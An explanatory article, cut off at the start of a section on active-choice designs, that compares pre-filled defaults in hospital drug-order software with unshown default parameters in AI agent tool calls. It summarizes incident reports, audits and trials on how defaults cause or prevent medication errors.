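# Hidden defaults in agent commands and what errors in hospital order entry teach about them

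## Pre-filled values in medical orders and agent commands

A default value, such as a printer's one copy or a calendar's one-hour meeting, takes effect unless someone supplies another. Most defaults save time and do no harm. A default becomes a safety problem when a person authorizes an action and a detail the software supplied is wrong for that case. Hospitals have known about this problem for decades because clinicians sign drug orders on screens that open partly filled in. The same problem now arises with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands. A person approves a command, and the tool that executes it fills in any values the command doesn't specify.

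The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects reports of medical errors, describes a morphine order in which someone accepted the dose time pre-filled by the software. That time was too soon after the patient's previous dose, so the patient received an extra dose and suffered temporary harm that needed treatment or intervention.

In a comparable hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to clear out the old backups of a billing database. The agent proposes to run `delete_backups` with the database set to "billing", and the user reads and approves that command. The tool also has a setting for the minimum age of the backups it deletes. Neither the user nor the agent entered a value for it, just as nobody typed the time of the morphine dose. The tool therefore applies its default of 30 days and deletes the year-end copies that the user meant to keep.

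### How a drug order works

Computerized order entry (often abbreviated CPOE) is software in which clinicians enter orders for drugs, tests and other care. The first systems handled medication orders, and current ones also cover tests, procedures and consultations, according to *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website. The software sends each order directly to the department that will act on it.

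A drug order has separate fields for the drug (amoxicillin, for example), dose (500), unit (milligrams), route (by mouth), frequency (every eight hours), start time (2 p.m. today) and duration (seven days). Together, these fields determine what the patient receives, so a value that looks reasonable on its own can still be wrong for the patient. Suppose a patient is given a painkiller in the emergency department at 1 p.m., and the ward's software pre-fills 2 p.m. as the start of a four-hourly schedule. If no one changes it, the patient gets two doses an hour apart, even though the drug, dose and frequency are what the physician intended.

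The prescriber, usually a physician, signs the order electronically, which releases it to the staff who carry it out. In a hospital, these normally include at least two more people: a pharmacist, who checks the order for allergies and interactions with the patient's other drugs and then releases the right quantity, and a nurse, who gives the drug. These later steps catch some serious mistakes. Lawes and Grissinger (2017), in *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology*, describe an order for 65,610 milligrams of aspirin that reached a pharmacist for approval. The patient's list of home medicines had an entry of 810 tablets a day, and the physician had reordered it unchanged, overriding the warnings about the maximum dose. The corrected order was for 81 milligrams, a single tablet. Pharmacists are still needed when orders are entered electronically. PSNet's *Computerized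 Provider Order Entry and Patient Safety* reports that specialist pharmacists on one cancer ward still found errors in chemotherapy orders that had gone through such a system.

Hospitals have good reasons to pre-fill order fields. The Pennsylvania agency's analyst, Erin Sparnon, gave standardization and efficiency as the main ones. For example, a healthy patient recovering from a given operation gets the painkiller, dose and delivery method that the hospital has preset for that operation. Default times let a hospital coordinate its staff so that drug rounds and blood draws happen together. Automatic stop times end a drug order after a fixed period unless a clinician renews it. Many hospitals also use order sets, which group orders for one condition or procedure, often with some items or details already selected. Lawes and Grissinger recommend standardized order sets to protect against error.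 A set can guide the prescriber to a suitable drug and dose, and it can include a companion order that a busy person might forget, such as a daily clotting test for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin.

On the whole, prescribing is safer with order entry than with paper. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols et al., 2014) pooled 16 hospital studies and found 54% fewer medication errors with order entry than with paper (risk ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60). Six of the studies also counted injuries caused by medication errors, and those fell by 53%. Individual results ranged from an 84% drop in errors to a doubling, and 13 of the 16 studies compared a hospital before and after the change, a design that cannot rule out other causes. PSNet's primer is more cautious about injuries, because other reviews found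 that order entry does not reliably prevent harm. It also describes a hospital study in which prescribing errors fell overall, but problems with the order-entry system accounted for almost half of the errors that remained. Returning to paper would bring back illegible handwriting and incomplete orders, so it is more useful to compare order-screen designs with each other than with paper.

### How an agent's tool call works

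An agent acts through tools, which are functions in other software, such as one that searches a mailbox or one that deletes a file. The agent's language model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given parameters, and conventional software runs the function.

Developers need an agreed format for such requests. The most widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard that Anthropic launched for connecting AI applications to external systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a server offers data and tools, and a client, the AI application on the user's side, connects to it. The project's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*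 (2026) reported that by August tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level. A single user request often produces several calls. For example, preparing for a meeting may involve the calendar, recent messages, related emails and shared documents.

With a person in the loop, a call under MCP goes through four steps.

1. The server gives the client a list of its tools. Each entry contains a tool schema, the machine-readable description of the tool's parameters. The schema can state what type of value each parameter takes, and it lists the required parameters. All the others are optional.
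2. The model picks a tool and writes a call. It has to supply the required parameters and may leave out the rest.
3. The client displays an approval prompt, the screen on which a person accepts or rejects the proposed action.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which checks the inputs, runs the function and returns the result.

The protocol leaves the third step largely to the developer of the client. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that clients show the user the tool's inputs before sending them. Neither recommendation is binding (the specification uses "should", not "must"), and the protocol prescribes no particular form of prompt. Showing the inputs is meant to stop a malicious or careless call from leaking data. A prompt can serve that purpose and still omit values that the server will add later, since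 those values are not in the call.

A server can also stop partway through a call and reply that it needs more input, such as a confirmation or a missing parameter. The client then gets the input and sends the call again with it attached. In MCP, such a request to the user is called elicitation.

### Passed and effective arguments

The passed arguments are the parameter values that the agent wrote into its tool call. The effective arguments are all the values the tool runs with, after the software has filled in the defaults. The tool in the backup example has one required parameter, `database`, and two optional ones. The `older_than_days` parameter sets the minimum age of a backup to delete, and `dry_run` sets whether the tool performs a dry run, which computes what a command would do without doing it.

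| Parameter | Passed argument | Effective argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `database` | "billing" | "billing" |
| `older_than_days` | none | 30 |
| `dry_run` | none | false |

The user approved a call with one value, but the tool ran with three. The two missing values determined whether the tool would delete anything and how much. Deleting backups is a consequential action, meaning one that is costly, hard to reverse or harmful if a parameter is wrong. A missing value in a weather lookup also makes the effective arguments differ from the passed ones, but it does almost no harm.

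Software engineers already use this pair of terms. In *The Tool Default Argument Is a Policy Decision in Disguise*, Pan gives the example of a search tool that receives only the query "outage" and runs with a limit of 20 results, a scope of "all", a three-second timeout and dry run switched off. Pan argues that models always supply required parameters but hardly ever supply optional ones, so defaults apply in the great majority of calls. This is a practitioner's observation from a blog post that gives no counts, but it fits how schemas work, since a model can omit an optional parameter without causing an error.

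The schema does not put the 30 into the call. MCP tool schemas follow JSON Schema, a general standard for describing structured data, and its `default` keyword only describes a value. The standard's validation text, JSON Schema (2020), groups the keyword with annotations such as a parameter's title and description, and only recommends that the default be a valid value for its parameter. The user documentation, JSON Schema's *Annotations*, states that validation does not use the keyword to fill in missing values. The keyword is usually used to tell readers that leaving the value out means the same as supplying the default.

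Other software therefore has to fill in the value, often the tool's own code and sometimes a library. The PHP library php-json-schema-model-generator reads the keyword and applies the default. Its documentation page, *Default values*, gives the example of an optional text field with the default "Not provided". The program gets "Not provided" if the input omits the field, but gets null, the marker for an empty value, if the input explicitly sets the field to null. Another library could treat both inputs alike or ignore the keyword.

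The schema is therefore not a reliable guide to what a tool will do. If a developer writes a default of 90 days into the schema of `delete_backups` but 30 into its code, a call that omits the parameter will still pass validation, and the code will use 30. The code will also use 30 if the developer leaves the `default` keyword out of the schema. To show the effective arguments, a client has to get them from the software that computes them.

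### Hidden and unnoticed defaults

A hidden default is one that takes effect without being shown to the person who approves the action. The 30 days in the backup example was set in the server's code, and the approval prompt displayed only the passed arguments, so the user could not have learned of it however carefully they read the prompt.

An unnoticed default is visible on the screen, but the person accepts it without deciding on it. The morphine order is probably an example. The report describes someone accepting a default time, which suggests that the time was visible. The clinician may have been focused on the drug and the dose, or the time may have looked like part of the form.

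Whether a default is hidden depends on the screen the approver saw. A value behind an "advanced options" link is a hidden default for a user who never opened the link. A default that the user saw, considered and left alone is neither hidden nor unnoticed. Order sets are supposed to work this way, with the hospital proposing a dose and the physician agreeing to it. Values that the agent makes up are not hidden defaults either. If the model had written 30 days into the call without the user asking for it, the figure would be a passed argument, which the prompt could display.

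The same value can move from one class to the other. If the developer of the backup tool changes the prompt to list all three effective arguments, the 30 days is no longer hidden. But a user who is on the sixth approval of the morning and looks only for the word "billing" will still approve the deletion, so the value is now an unnoticed default. The change still helps, because a careful user can now catch the error, which was impossible before. We can't determine from a definition how many users will catch it, because that depends on how much attention they pay.

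The aspirin order gives some reason for doubt. Its dose was hundreds of times too high, and the physician sent it to the pharmacist despite the system's warnings about the maximum dose. In Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks*, a pediatric hospitalist raises the same worry about order sets, objecting to those that open with every medication already checked. The prescriber can see all the medications in such a set and still sign for them without having chosen any.

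## Medication errors from pre-filled fields and order sets

The extra morphine dose is one of 324 incidents that Erin Sparnon and other analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority published in September 2013. Hospitals in Pennsylvania must report errors and unsafe conditions to the agency even when no patient is harmed, so its database includes many mistakes with no lasting consequence. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the analysts started with 1,249 reports of events between June 2004 and February 2013 and kept the 487 that contained the word "default". They checked each one and confirmed that 324 concerned a default value in the hospital's software.

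### What went wrong in the Pennsylvania incidents

Most of the errors the analysts counted were wrong-time errors (200), followed by 71 wrong-dose errors and 28 cases in which an automatic stop ended a treatment inappropriately. The rest included drugs ordered by the wrong route. Times are probably harder to preset than doses because a fixed schedule doesn't depend on when the patient had the last dose.

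In 314 incidents (97%), the error did no harm, and six more were unsafe conditions that had not led to a harmful event. Four patients suffered temporary harm. One was the patient who got the extra morphine, and another received too much muscle relaxant because someone accepted a default dose higher than intended. The other two had to be admitted to hospital or stay longer because of the error.

Relias Media reprints the accounts of those two cases. In the first, a physician's antibiotic order carried a default stop time of 48 hours. Nobody renewed it when it lapsed or ordered another antibiotic for the next two days. The patient's temperature then rose to 102.3°F (39.1°C), and the physician restarted the drug. In the second, a physician ordered twice-daily desmopressin nasal spray, which makes the body retain water. A pre-checked box on the order assigned the drug to respiratory therapists,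 who did not give it at that hospital. The nurses assumed the therapists were handling it. The patient missed five doses, and staff discovered this only when the physician asked a nurse about the patient's rising sodium level.

Both orders had the right drug. The mistakes were in a stop time and a box recording who gives the spray, details that a busy prescriber may not think of as part of the treatment.

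These figures don't measure the risk of using a default. Calculating that would require the total number of orders that contained one, but the database only holds orders that somebody reported. Rishi Agrawal, the pediatric hospitalist who objects to order sets with every drug already checked, told Relias Media that the analysis also leaves out the times the same software prevented an error. The 97% without harm is also a share of reported incidents, so it could be too high if staff readily report harmless errors, or too low if they don't bother to.

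The number of reports also depends on the questions in the reporting form. In April 2015 the Pennsylvania agency added a question about whether health software had caused or contributed to the event. Lawes and Grissinger show that reports of software-related medication errors then rose 45%, from 274 in the second quarter of that year to 397 in the fourth. A rise that large so soon after the new question reflects reporting habits more than hospital software. They also counted 889 reports in the first half of 2016, eight of which involved harm to a patient. Those 889 cover every kind of software problem, so they aren't directly comparable with the 324.

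### How many of the wrong values were on the screen

Of the 324 reports, 168 also indicated where the wrong value came from. In 128 of them, someone had failed to change a default. In 19, the software had replaced a value someone had entered, and in 16, the software had filled a field that someone had left blank. The remaining five probably include cases where the user could not change the default, a cause that I Advance Senior Care also lists.

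Of the 168 reports that gave a source, 128 (76%) involved unchanged defaults. Another 156 reports gave no source. Most of the unchanged defaults were probably visible but unnoticed, since a report that someone "failed to change" a value implies that the value was there to change. Overwritten or filled-in values accounted for 35 reports (21%). Many of those were probably hidden defaults, because the software supplied them after the user had finished with the field. This split between unnoticed and hidden defaults is only an estimate, because a pre-filled field can sit outside the part of the screen the user looked at, and an overwritten value can reappear on a summary the user could have read.

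Sparnon and Marella's earlier study of the same database found the opposite pattern. Of 3,099 reports related to electronic records from June 2004 to May 2012, 291 involved default values. In 70 of these (24%), a user had failed to change a pre-filled value. In the other 221 (76%), the system had inserted a default, often for the start time, after a person had entered the order.

| Source of the wrong value | Earlier study, reports to May 2012 | Default-value study, reports to February 2013 |
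| --- | --- | --- |
| A person left a default unchanged | 70 (24%) | 128 (76%) |
| The software replaced an entry or filled a blank | 221 (76%) | 35 (21%) |
| Other | none | 5 (3%) |

The reversal probably comes from how the two studies selected and sorted reports. A change in hospital practice can't explain it, because the study periods overlap almost completely. In the earlier study, a single analyst put each default-value report in one of two groups, while the later study gave no source for nearly half of its reports. A report of a wrong start time, with no explanation of how the time got there, might have counted as a system error in the earlier study and as unexplained in the later one. The hidden share in Pennsylvania could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to about three quarters.

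The lower figure may be too low. Sparnon and Marella point out that nurses and physicians usually recognize when they have entered something wrong, but rarely know enough about the software to suspect a fault in it. The later study also found its cases by searching for the word "default", which a nurse who didn't know the software had changed a time would have had no reason to use.

In one of their examples, a pharmacist entered the correct start day for enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, but the connection between the pharmacy's software and the program nurses use to give drugs moved the start to the next day. This change was hidden from the pharmacist. The nurse could have compared the two dates but signed off the order without checking, so the change went unnoticed and the patient missed a dose.

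A blank field can cause harm even if the software shows no default value in it. Sparnon and Marella describe a physician who wanted a patient to have magnesium oxide twice a day for two days, four doses in all. The physician left the stop date empty and typed the limit into a free-text box. Because an empty stop date meant the order would continue, and the pharmacist and nurses overlooked the text, the patient received six doses.

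### A default frequency that passed every check

*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) discusses a case that gives the whole sequence of events. Incident counts lack that detail, so they can't show why the checks after signing fail. The patient was a 33-year-old man with epilepsy that was hard to control. He had stopped taking his usual drug because of a rash, and his seizures had increased. A hospital brought them under control and sent him home two days later with a prescription for phenytoin, another epilepsy drug.

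1. The plan was 500 milligrams once a day, and the resident (a physician in training) wrote this correctly in the discharge note.
2. The resident was relatively unfamiliar with the record system and did not notice that its default frequency for phenytoin was three times a day. The prescription therefore came to 1,500 milligrams a day.
3. The system displayed an alert, as it does when a phenytoin dose is much greater than normal. The resident overrode it.
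4. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode a dosing alert as well.
5. The patient's community pharmacy filled the prescription without questioning it.
6. The patient took the drug three times a day for two days. His mother noticed that he had difficulty walking and called the medical team, who found the error and corrected the frequency.

The patient had temporary symptoms of phenytoin poisoning and no lasting harm. The hospital then changed its default for phenytoin to once a day. This protects the next patient with the same plan, but it makes the opposite error possible for anyone who should take the drug in divided doses.

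The resident's intention was in the discharge note, but the alert only compared the dose with a normal range. A physician who has seen many such alerts for acceptable orders may assume that this order is acceptable too. The community pharmacist had a prescription with the drug, dose and frequency all filled in, and nothing on it showed that the software had supplied the frequency.

Staff at two British hospitals described the same difficulty in four focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 physicians, reported in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues, 2018). Participants said that prescribers inadvertently accepted the complete orders that the software proposes when they pick a drug. One physician's impression was that 30 to 40% of the notes pharmacists attach to prescriptions concern doses that differ from the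 standard one. Another physician said that, on reading such a note, they could not tell whether an earlier colleague had chosen the unusual value on purpose or had left the default in place. The patient's notes often gave no reason for the change.

The pharmacists added that defaults are least useful on admission wards. A prescriber there is trying to record what the patient already takes at home, so the usual dose is the wrong starting point.

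### The Sydney audit

Voluntary reports and single cases depend on someone noticing the error. In *The safety of electronic prescribing*, Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013) instead had three clinical pharmacists, independent of the hospitals, review the medication records of 629 admissions for errors. The admissions were to geriatric, psychiatric and cardiology wards at two teaching hospitals in Sydney, each of which had recently introduced a different commercial prescribing system.

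In Cerner Millennium, used for 164 of the admissions, prescribers mostly picked an order sentence with the drug's details already filled in and edited it where necessary. In MedChart, used for the other 465, most prescribers built the order field by field, choosing from menus or typing.

The pharmacists found 1,164 prescribing errors. The researchers classified 493 of them (42%) as system-related, meaning that the software's design had very probably contributed and that another cause, such as ignorance about the drug, was unlikely. They sometimes tried to recreate an error in the software to understand how it had happened. The 493 errors amount to 78 per 100 admissions, and only 11 were potentially serious. Hospital staff had caught 66 of the 493 (13%) before the audit but had missed eight of the 11 potentially serious ones. This low detection rate also suggests that a database of voluntary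 reports leaves out many such errors.

The next table gives the errors per 100 admissions by mechanism, calculated from the counts of Westbrook and colleagues.

| Mechanism | MedChart | Cerner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong item picked from a menu | 38.3 | 22.0 |
| Mistake in editing an existing order | 12.9 | 26.8 |
| Default date or time left unchanged | 3.2 | 17.1 |
| Other new tasks and limitations of the system | 14.0 | 30.5 |
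| Mistake in building a new order | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| All system-related errors | 70.5 | 100.6 |

The unchanged defaults came from a rule that scheduled the first dose of a once-daily drug for 8 a.m. unless the prescriber changed the time. An antibiotic ordered at 3 p.m. was therefore not due until 17 hours later. Depending on what the patient had already received, this could lead to a missed dose or an extra one. Brown, Mulcaster and colleagues found similar problems when they reviewed 34 studies in *A Systematic Review Of The Types And Causes Of Prescribing Errors*. Prescribers who ordered a drug late in the day for that same day sometimes found that the software had put it off until the next. For a patient with Parkinson's disease, a badly timed dose of carbidopa/levodopa can bring on more movement symptoms. In one case, a patient took the HIV drug efavirenz at night and got a second dose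 the next morning because the software had set the daily dose to 9 a.m.

MedChart had 3.2 unchanged defaults per 100 admissions and Cerner had 17.1, but the rest of the data weakens the evidence that MedChart's design handled default times far better. MedChart users made 60 editing errors, 59 of which resulted in a wrong time, and most of those happened while the prescriber was changing a default time. Adding these 59 errors, or 12.7 per 100 admissions, to the unchanged defaults gives MedChart a total of as many as 15.9, close to Cerner's 17.1. Cerner users tended to leave a wrong time in place, whereas MedChart users tended to replace it with another wrong time. Timing errors of all kinds differed much less than unchanged defaults did, at 28 per 100 admissions with Cerner and 19 with MedChart.

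Prescribers who notice a default can still end up with a wrong value, because they have to work out the right one and enter it properly. Westbrook and colleagues regard deciding whether to change a default time as an extra mental task that paper charts did not require, and they question whether default times are worth the errors.

*Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* reports that prescribing errors at the hospitals fell overall, from 406 to 185 per 100 admissions, with the two systems in place. The researchers estimate that the software prevented 299 errors of the traditional kinds for every 78 it helped to cause. The study separates clinical errors, such as a wrong dose or time, from procedural ones. On the wards that received the systems, clinical errors rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission, but without the system-related errors they would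 have fallen to 0.83. The overall improvement must therefore have come from procedural errors, and faults in the software's design cancelled out the benefit for clinical errors.

The audit covered only a few wards at two hospitals, and the pharmacists could not detect a wrong choice that looked reasonable for the patient. Errors from unchanged defaults often do look reasonable, so the count of 43 unchanged dates and times across both hospitals may be low. The hospitals also kept different drugs on paper charts, which makes the two systems harder to compare.

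### Errors from menus and from predefined orders

Replacing bad defaults with empty fields could introduce other errors, because the prescriber then has to choose each value. In the Sydney data, wrong menu choices caused 214 of the 493 system-related errors, five times as many as default dates and times left unchanged.

With MedChart, the most common result was a tablet or capsule strength that could not make up the intended dose. One prescriber selected a 50-milligram capsule of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, for a 75-milligram dose. Another chose 5-milligram tablets of the steroid prednisolone for a 4-milligram dose. With Cerner, the most common result was a wrong route. One prescriber editing an order for an intravenous saline drip picked "epidural" from the list. This would have sent the fluid into the space around the spinal cord, but a nurse caught the error.

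Unit menus are especially dangerous because one wrong choice can multiply a dose. Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, compared handwritten and electronic prescribing in a London intensive care unit. Errors fell from 6.7% of prescriptions on paper to 4.8% on the computer, but all three errors that could have caused permanent harm or death occurred on the computer. In one, a physician used pull-down menus to order diamorphine, a strong opioid, at 7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of the intended 7 milligrams. Staff intercepted the order, which could have given the patient 70 times the intended dose. The physician chose that unit rather than accepting a default, but defaults can also contribute to unit errors. Sparnon and Marella found 18 unit errors in their Pennsylvania reports, with a default listed as a contributing factor in three.

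The first item in a menu also works somewhat like a default. In one of Pontefract and colleagues' focus groups, a pharmacist gave the example of Seretide, an asthma drug that comes in several inhaler devices. The pharmacist said that the Accuhaler comes first in the alphabetical list and prescribers just leave that choice in place.

Westbrook and colleagues suggest that predefined orders could prevent some of these mistakes, since a prescriber who picks one complete order makes fewer separate choices. Selection errors were about 1.7 times as frequent per admission with MedChart as with Cerner (38.3 versus 22.0). The Westbrook team reports that they were four times as frequent, and Baysari and Raban repeat this in a later review, but that figure is an odds ratio based on the share of each system's errors that were selection errors.

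Even that smaller difference may not come from the predefined orders alone, and the Cerner hospital still had more system-related errors in total. Some of its errors occurred instead when prescribers edited predefined orders. One prescriber wanted 1 milliliter of nystatin drops, an antifungal, by mouth four times a day. The prescriber chose the predefined order for the skin cream, which was at the top of a long menu, and tried to adapt it. The finished order was for 10 milliliters of cream every four days, with the wrong form, dose, route and frequency.

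Other prescribers leave a predefined order unchanged and correct it in a comment. Brown and colleagues describe orders whose structured part reads "twice daily" while the free text specifies three doses a day. Such comments are easy to miss. Lawes and Grissinger found 56 errors in their 2016 reports that arose from communication within the record. In 39 of them, a prescriber had typed instructions into a comment field and the pharmacist or nurse had overlooked the contradiction.

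Predefined orders can also be wrong from the start. The Sydney pharmacists traced eight errors to order sentences at the Cerner hospital that contained a mistake, although the hospital had reviewed its sentences rigorously. Eight is few compared with the thousands of sentences in the system, but a faulty sentence can affect every patient for whom a physician selects it, whereas a prescriber's slip affects only one. The hospital corrected the faulty sentences after the audit, and the two sites also changed some default times and moved frequently used items to the top of long menus. MedChart's developer began to display predefined orders on the first prescribing screen to discourage physicians from building orders by hand.

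### Order sets

A default field affects one detail of one order, while an order set can add whole treatments. Both Sydney systems let a prescriber select a group of related orders with a single click and then sign for the whole group once.

A prescriber's inattention leads to omissions when the items in an order set start unchecked, and to unwanted treatment when they start checked. Preselection therefore makes sense for a treatment that nearly all of the set's intended patients should have and that does little harm to the others, but it is a poor choice for a drug that is dangerous to a recognizable minority.

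The best-documented benefit comes from an intensive care unit in Bristol, England. In January 2010 the unit added chlorhexidine mouthwash, an antiseptic, to its prescribing template as a default prescription. The share of eligible patients who received it rose from about 55% to 90.4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *structure of electronic decision aid prompts affects prescribing*. The unit had also removed hydroxyethyl starch, an intravenous fluid, from the template in April 2009, and fewer patients then received it. Both are before-and-after comparisons in a single unit, so other changes in care may have contributed, but they probably don't explain all of the 35-percentage-point increase in mouthwash use.

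About a third of the eligible patients received a drug they would not have received under the old template, though nothing about those patients had changed. If the default had been a poor choice, it might have affected just as many of them.

A cluster-randomized trial covering 9,595 hospital encounters supports the main finding with a stronger design. Its admission order set opened with a non-opioid painkiller already checked for some groups of patients and not for others. Preselection increased the prescribing of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs, such as ibuprofen) at admission, and NSAID-related adverse events did not increase. Trials that changed default quantities test whether defaults also influence the amounts ordered. In another evaluation, an admission order set increased the number of patients prescribed protection against blood clots and a diabetic diet, and reduced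 inappropriate laboratory tests. That evaluation compared using the set with not using it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of checking items in advance.

The clearest example of an order set applied to the wrong patient also involves NSAIDs, which can trigger attacks in some people with asthma. In one of the studies that Brown and colleagues reviewed, doctors described a patient with asthma who was given an NSAID that was "hidden" in an order set. It is unclear from the account whether the drug was off the screen or just easy to overlook in a list, so it could be a hidden default or an unnoticed one. The case does not contradict the trial, because an average over thousands of encounters can show no increase in harm even if one patient in a small high-risk group gets a drug that a physician who had stopped to think would have left out.

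Some drugs may not suit a fixed dose in an order set. Brown and colleagues give the example of azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system. The right dose depends on the patient's weight, the disease, laboratory results and the activity of an enzyme that breaks the drug down. They warn that a list of suggested doses may confuse the prescriber if the software can't account for these factors.

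An item in an order set may also duplicate something the patient is already receiving, and software doesn't always detect the overlap. In one system in the review by Brown and colleagues, a prescriber could order metoprolol, a heart drug, as both a tablet and an injection without any duplicate warning. Lawes and Grissinger describe a patient who was given acetaminophen by mouth about an hour after an intravenous dose, also with no alert. Neither account mentions an order set, but one with acetaminophen already checked would create the same hazard for a patient who had just received the drug intravenously. It is unclear how often this happens. The Sydney audit found only one duplicated order among its 493 system-related errors, but most prescribers at the MedChart hospital wrote their orders individually instead of using sets.

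Order sets at Agrawal's hospital, La Rabida Children's Hospital in Chicago, list the usual medications but leave them unchecked. The prescriber has to check each one and, in most cases, edit the details. This gives up the kind of gain that Bristol saw, but it makes the prescriber decide on every drug. Agrawal also warns that when software requires too much clicking and scrolling, physicians are tempted to accept default values just to get through the order.

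### Mechanisms of error

The mechanisms overlap. For example, a wrong time in an order may be an unchanged default or one that the software wrote over a correct entry. Where the original account is unclear, the last column gives the most likely mechanism.

| Mechanism | Clinical example | Could the person who signed have seen the wrong value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged default | A resident leaves phenytoin at the default of three times a day instead of once a day (Baysari). | Yes |
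| Overwritten entry | A pharmacist enters the right start day for enoxaparin, and a link between two programs moves it to the next day (Sparnon and Marella). | The pharmacist could not; the nurse who signed off the order later could |
| Blank filled by the software | The software sets a daily efavirenz dose to 9 a.m., hours after the patient's night-time dose (Brown and colleagues). | Unclear; only if the software displayed the time before signing |
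| Wrong unit | A physician picks 7 mg/kg of diamorphine from a menu instead of 7 mg (Shulman and colleagues). | Yes; the physician chose it |
| Wrong time | A once-daily antibiotic ordered at 3 p.m. is due to start at 8 a.m. the next day (Westbrook and colleagues). | Probably |
| Bundled item | An order set includes an NSAID, and the patient has asthma (Brown and colleagues). | Unclear; the doctors called the drug "hidden" |
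| Outdated or unsuitable value | A checked box assigns desmopressin to respiratory therapists, who don't give it at that hospital (Relias Media). | Probably, but the prescriber may not have known that it was wrong |

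## How strongly defaults change what prescribers order

Incident reports show that a default can mislead a prescriber, but not how often prescribers would have ordered something else without it. Researchers can estimate that by changing a default and counting the orders that follow. Much of this research concerns the number of tablets on opioid prescriptions for patients going home in pain. Hospitals want to keep that number low because leftover tablets can lead to misuse and overdose. The number is also easy to study because prescribers can see and change it, and the software records every value.

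### The Bronx trial

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial at all 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments of a medical center in the Bronx, New York. The trial randomized sites rather than patients so that most prescribers would see only one version. At 18 sites, new prescriptions for common short-acting opioids defaulted to 10 tablets. The other 18 kept their old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank field. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, from six months before the change to 18 months after it.

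The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites with the new default, and from 28.4% to 36.0% at the control sites. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, the researchers attribute a rise of 7.6 percentage points to the default (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). A study of the intervention sites alone would have found a rise of nearly 16 points, about twice the adjusted estimate, because opioid prescribing was falling anyway. Prescribers often overrode the new default, since 46% of prescriptions at those sites were still for more than 10 tablets.

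The average prescription shrank by 2.1 tablets (0.9 to 3.3) relative to the control sites. This figure is less secure than the first because it depends on the statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the average fell less at the intervention sites (6.9 tablets) than at the control sites (10.4). A few very large prescriptions probably distort these averages, which ranged from 25 to 45 tablets, while the median prescription was for 10 to 15.

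In the 30 days after the first prescription, the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of patients who got another opioid prescription (0.5 percentage points higher with the new default, −0.7 to 1.8) or in primary care visits, emergency visits or hospital admissions. Across the first and any later prescriptions, patients at the intervention sites received 2.7 fewer tablets, but the difference in the total amount of opioid, measured in morphine equivalents, was no longer statistically significant. Bachhuber and colleagues could not see prescriptions or visits outside their own medical center and had no data on patients' pain.

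A less reassuring exploratory analysis compared patients on schedule II opioids, the more tightly controlled group that includes oxycodone, with patients on less restricted ones. The new default raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points more in the schedule II group, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more. It also raised that group's 30-day opioid total, relative to the other group's, by the equivalent of about five oxycodone tablets. These results suggest that one default for all opioids was too low for some patients, who may have gone home with too little pain relief. The evidence is weaker than the main result because the analysis was one of several subgroup comparisons.

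### Other trials of a changed default

Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, tested several default quantities. In two California emergency departments, they randomly switched the default among 5 tablets, 10 tablets, 15 tablets and a blank field over five four-week blocks, without telling the staff. The 104 prescribers wrote 4,320 opioid prescriptions. For each extra tablet in the default, they prescribed 0.19 more tablets (0.15 to 0.22). HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) gives a lower figure, 0.08, from a model that adjusted for other factors. At those rates, cutting a default by 10 tablets would reduce the average prescription by 0.8 to 1.9 tablets.

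Of 15 comparisons between default settings, eight showed fewer tablets with the lower default and six showed no difference. In the remaining one, prescribers ordered 1.4 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12. According to Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020), 12 and 20 were the old defaults, one at each hospital, and the researchers took the data for them from the weeks before and after the randomized blocks. A difference between the hospitals could therefore explain that increase.

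Defaults had a much larger effect in a Michigan study. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, lowered the default number of opioid doses in an order set for tonsillectomy patients aged 12 to 25 from 30 to 12. The share of patients prescribed exactly 12 doses rose from 1.4% to 44.3%, while the share in a comparison group on another surgical service stayed close to zero. The number of doses prescribed fell by 29% relative to that group. So many surgeons may have adopted the new default because the patients were all having the same operation and the surgeons already tended to prescribe a standard amount.

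The researchers report no change in refills, but their estimate was an increase of 22.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 45.5. With 237 patients, the study was too small to rule out a substantial rise. Most of the estimated increase came from a fall in refills in the comparison group, which may have been unrelated to the default.

Changing a default still seems to affect what prescribers order even when they are told about the change. In *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024) announced by email and at staff meetings that a San Francisco emergency department would lower its default from 20 tablets to 12. The average prescription then fell from 14.0 tablets to 12.0. The study had no control group, and the announcement may have caused part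 of the drop by reminding clinicians of the risks of opioids.

### Removing the default

An active choice design has no default, so someone must enter a value before proceeding. This might seem the obvious remedy for unnoticed defaults, because there is no preset value to accept.

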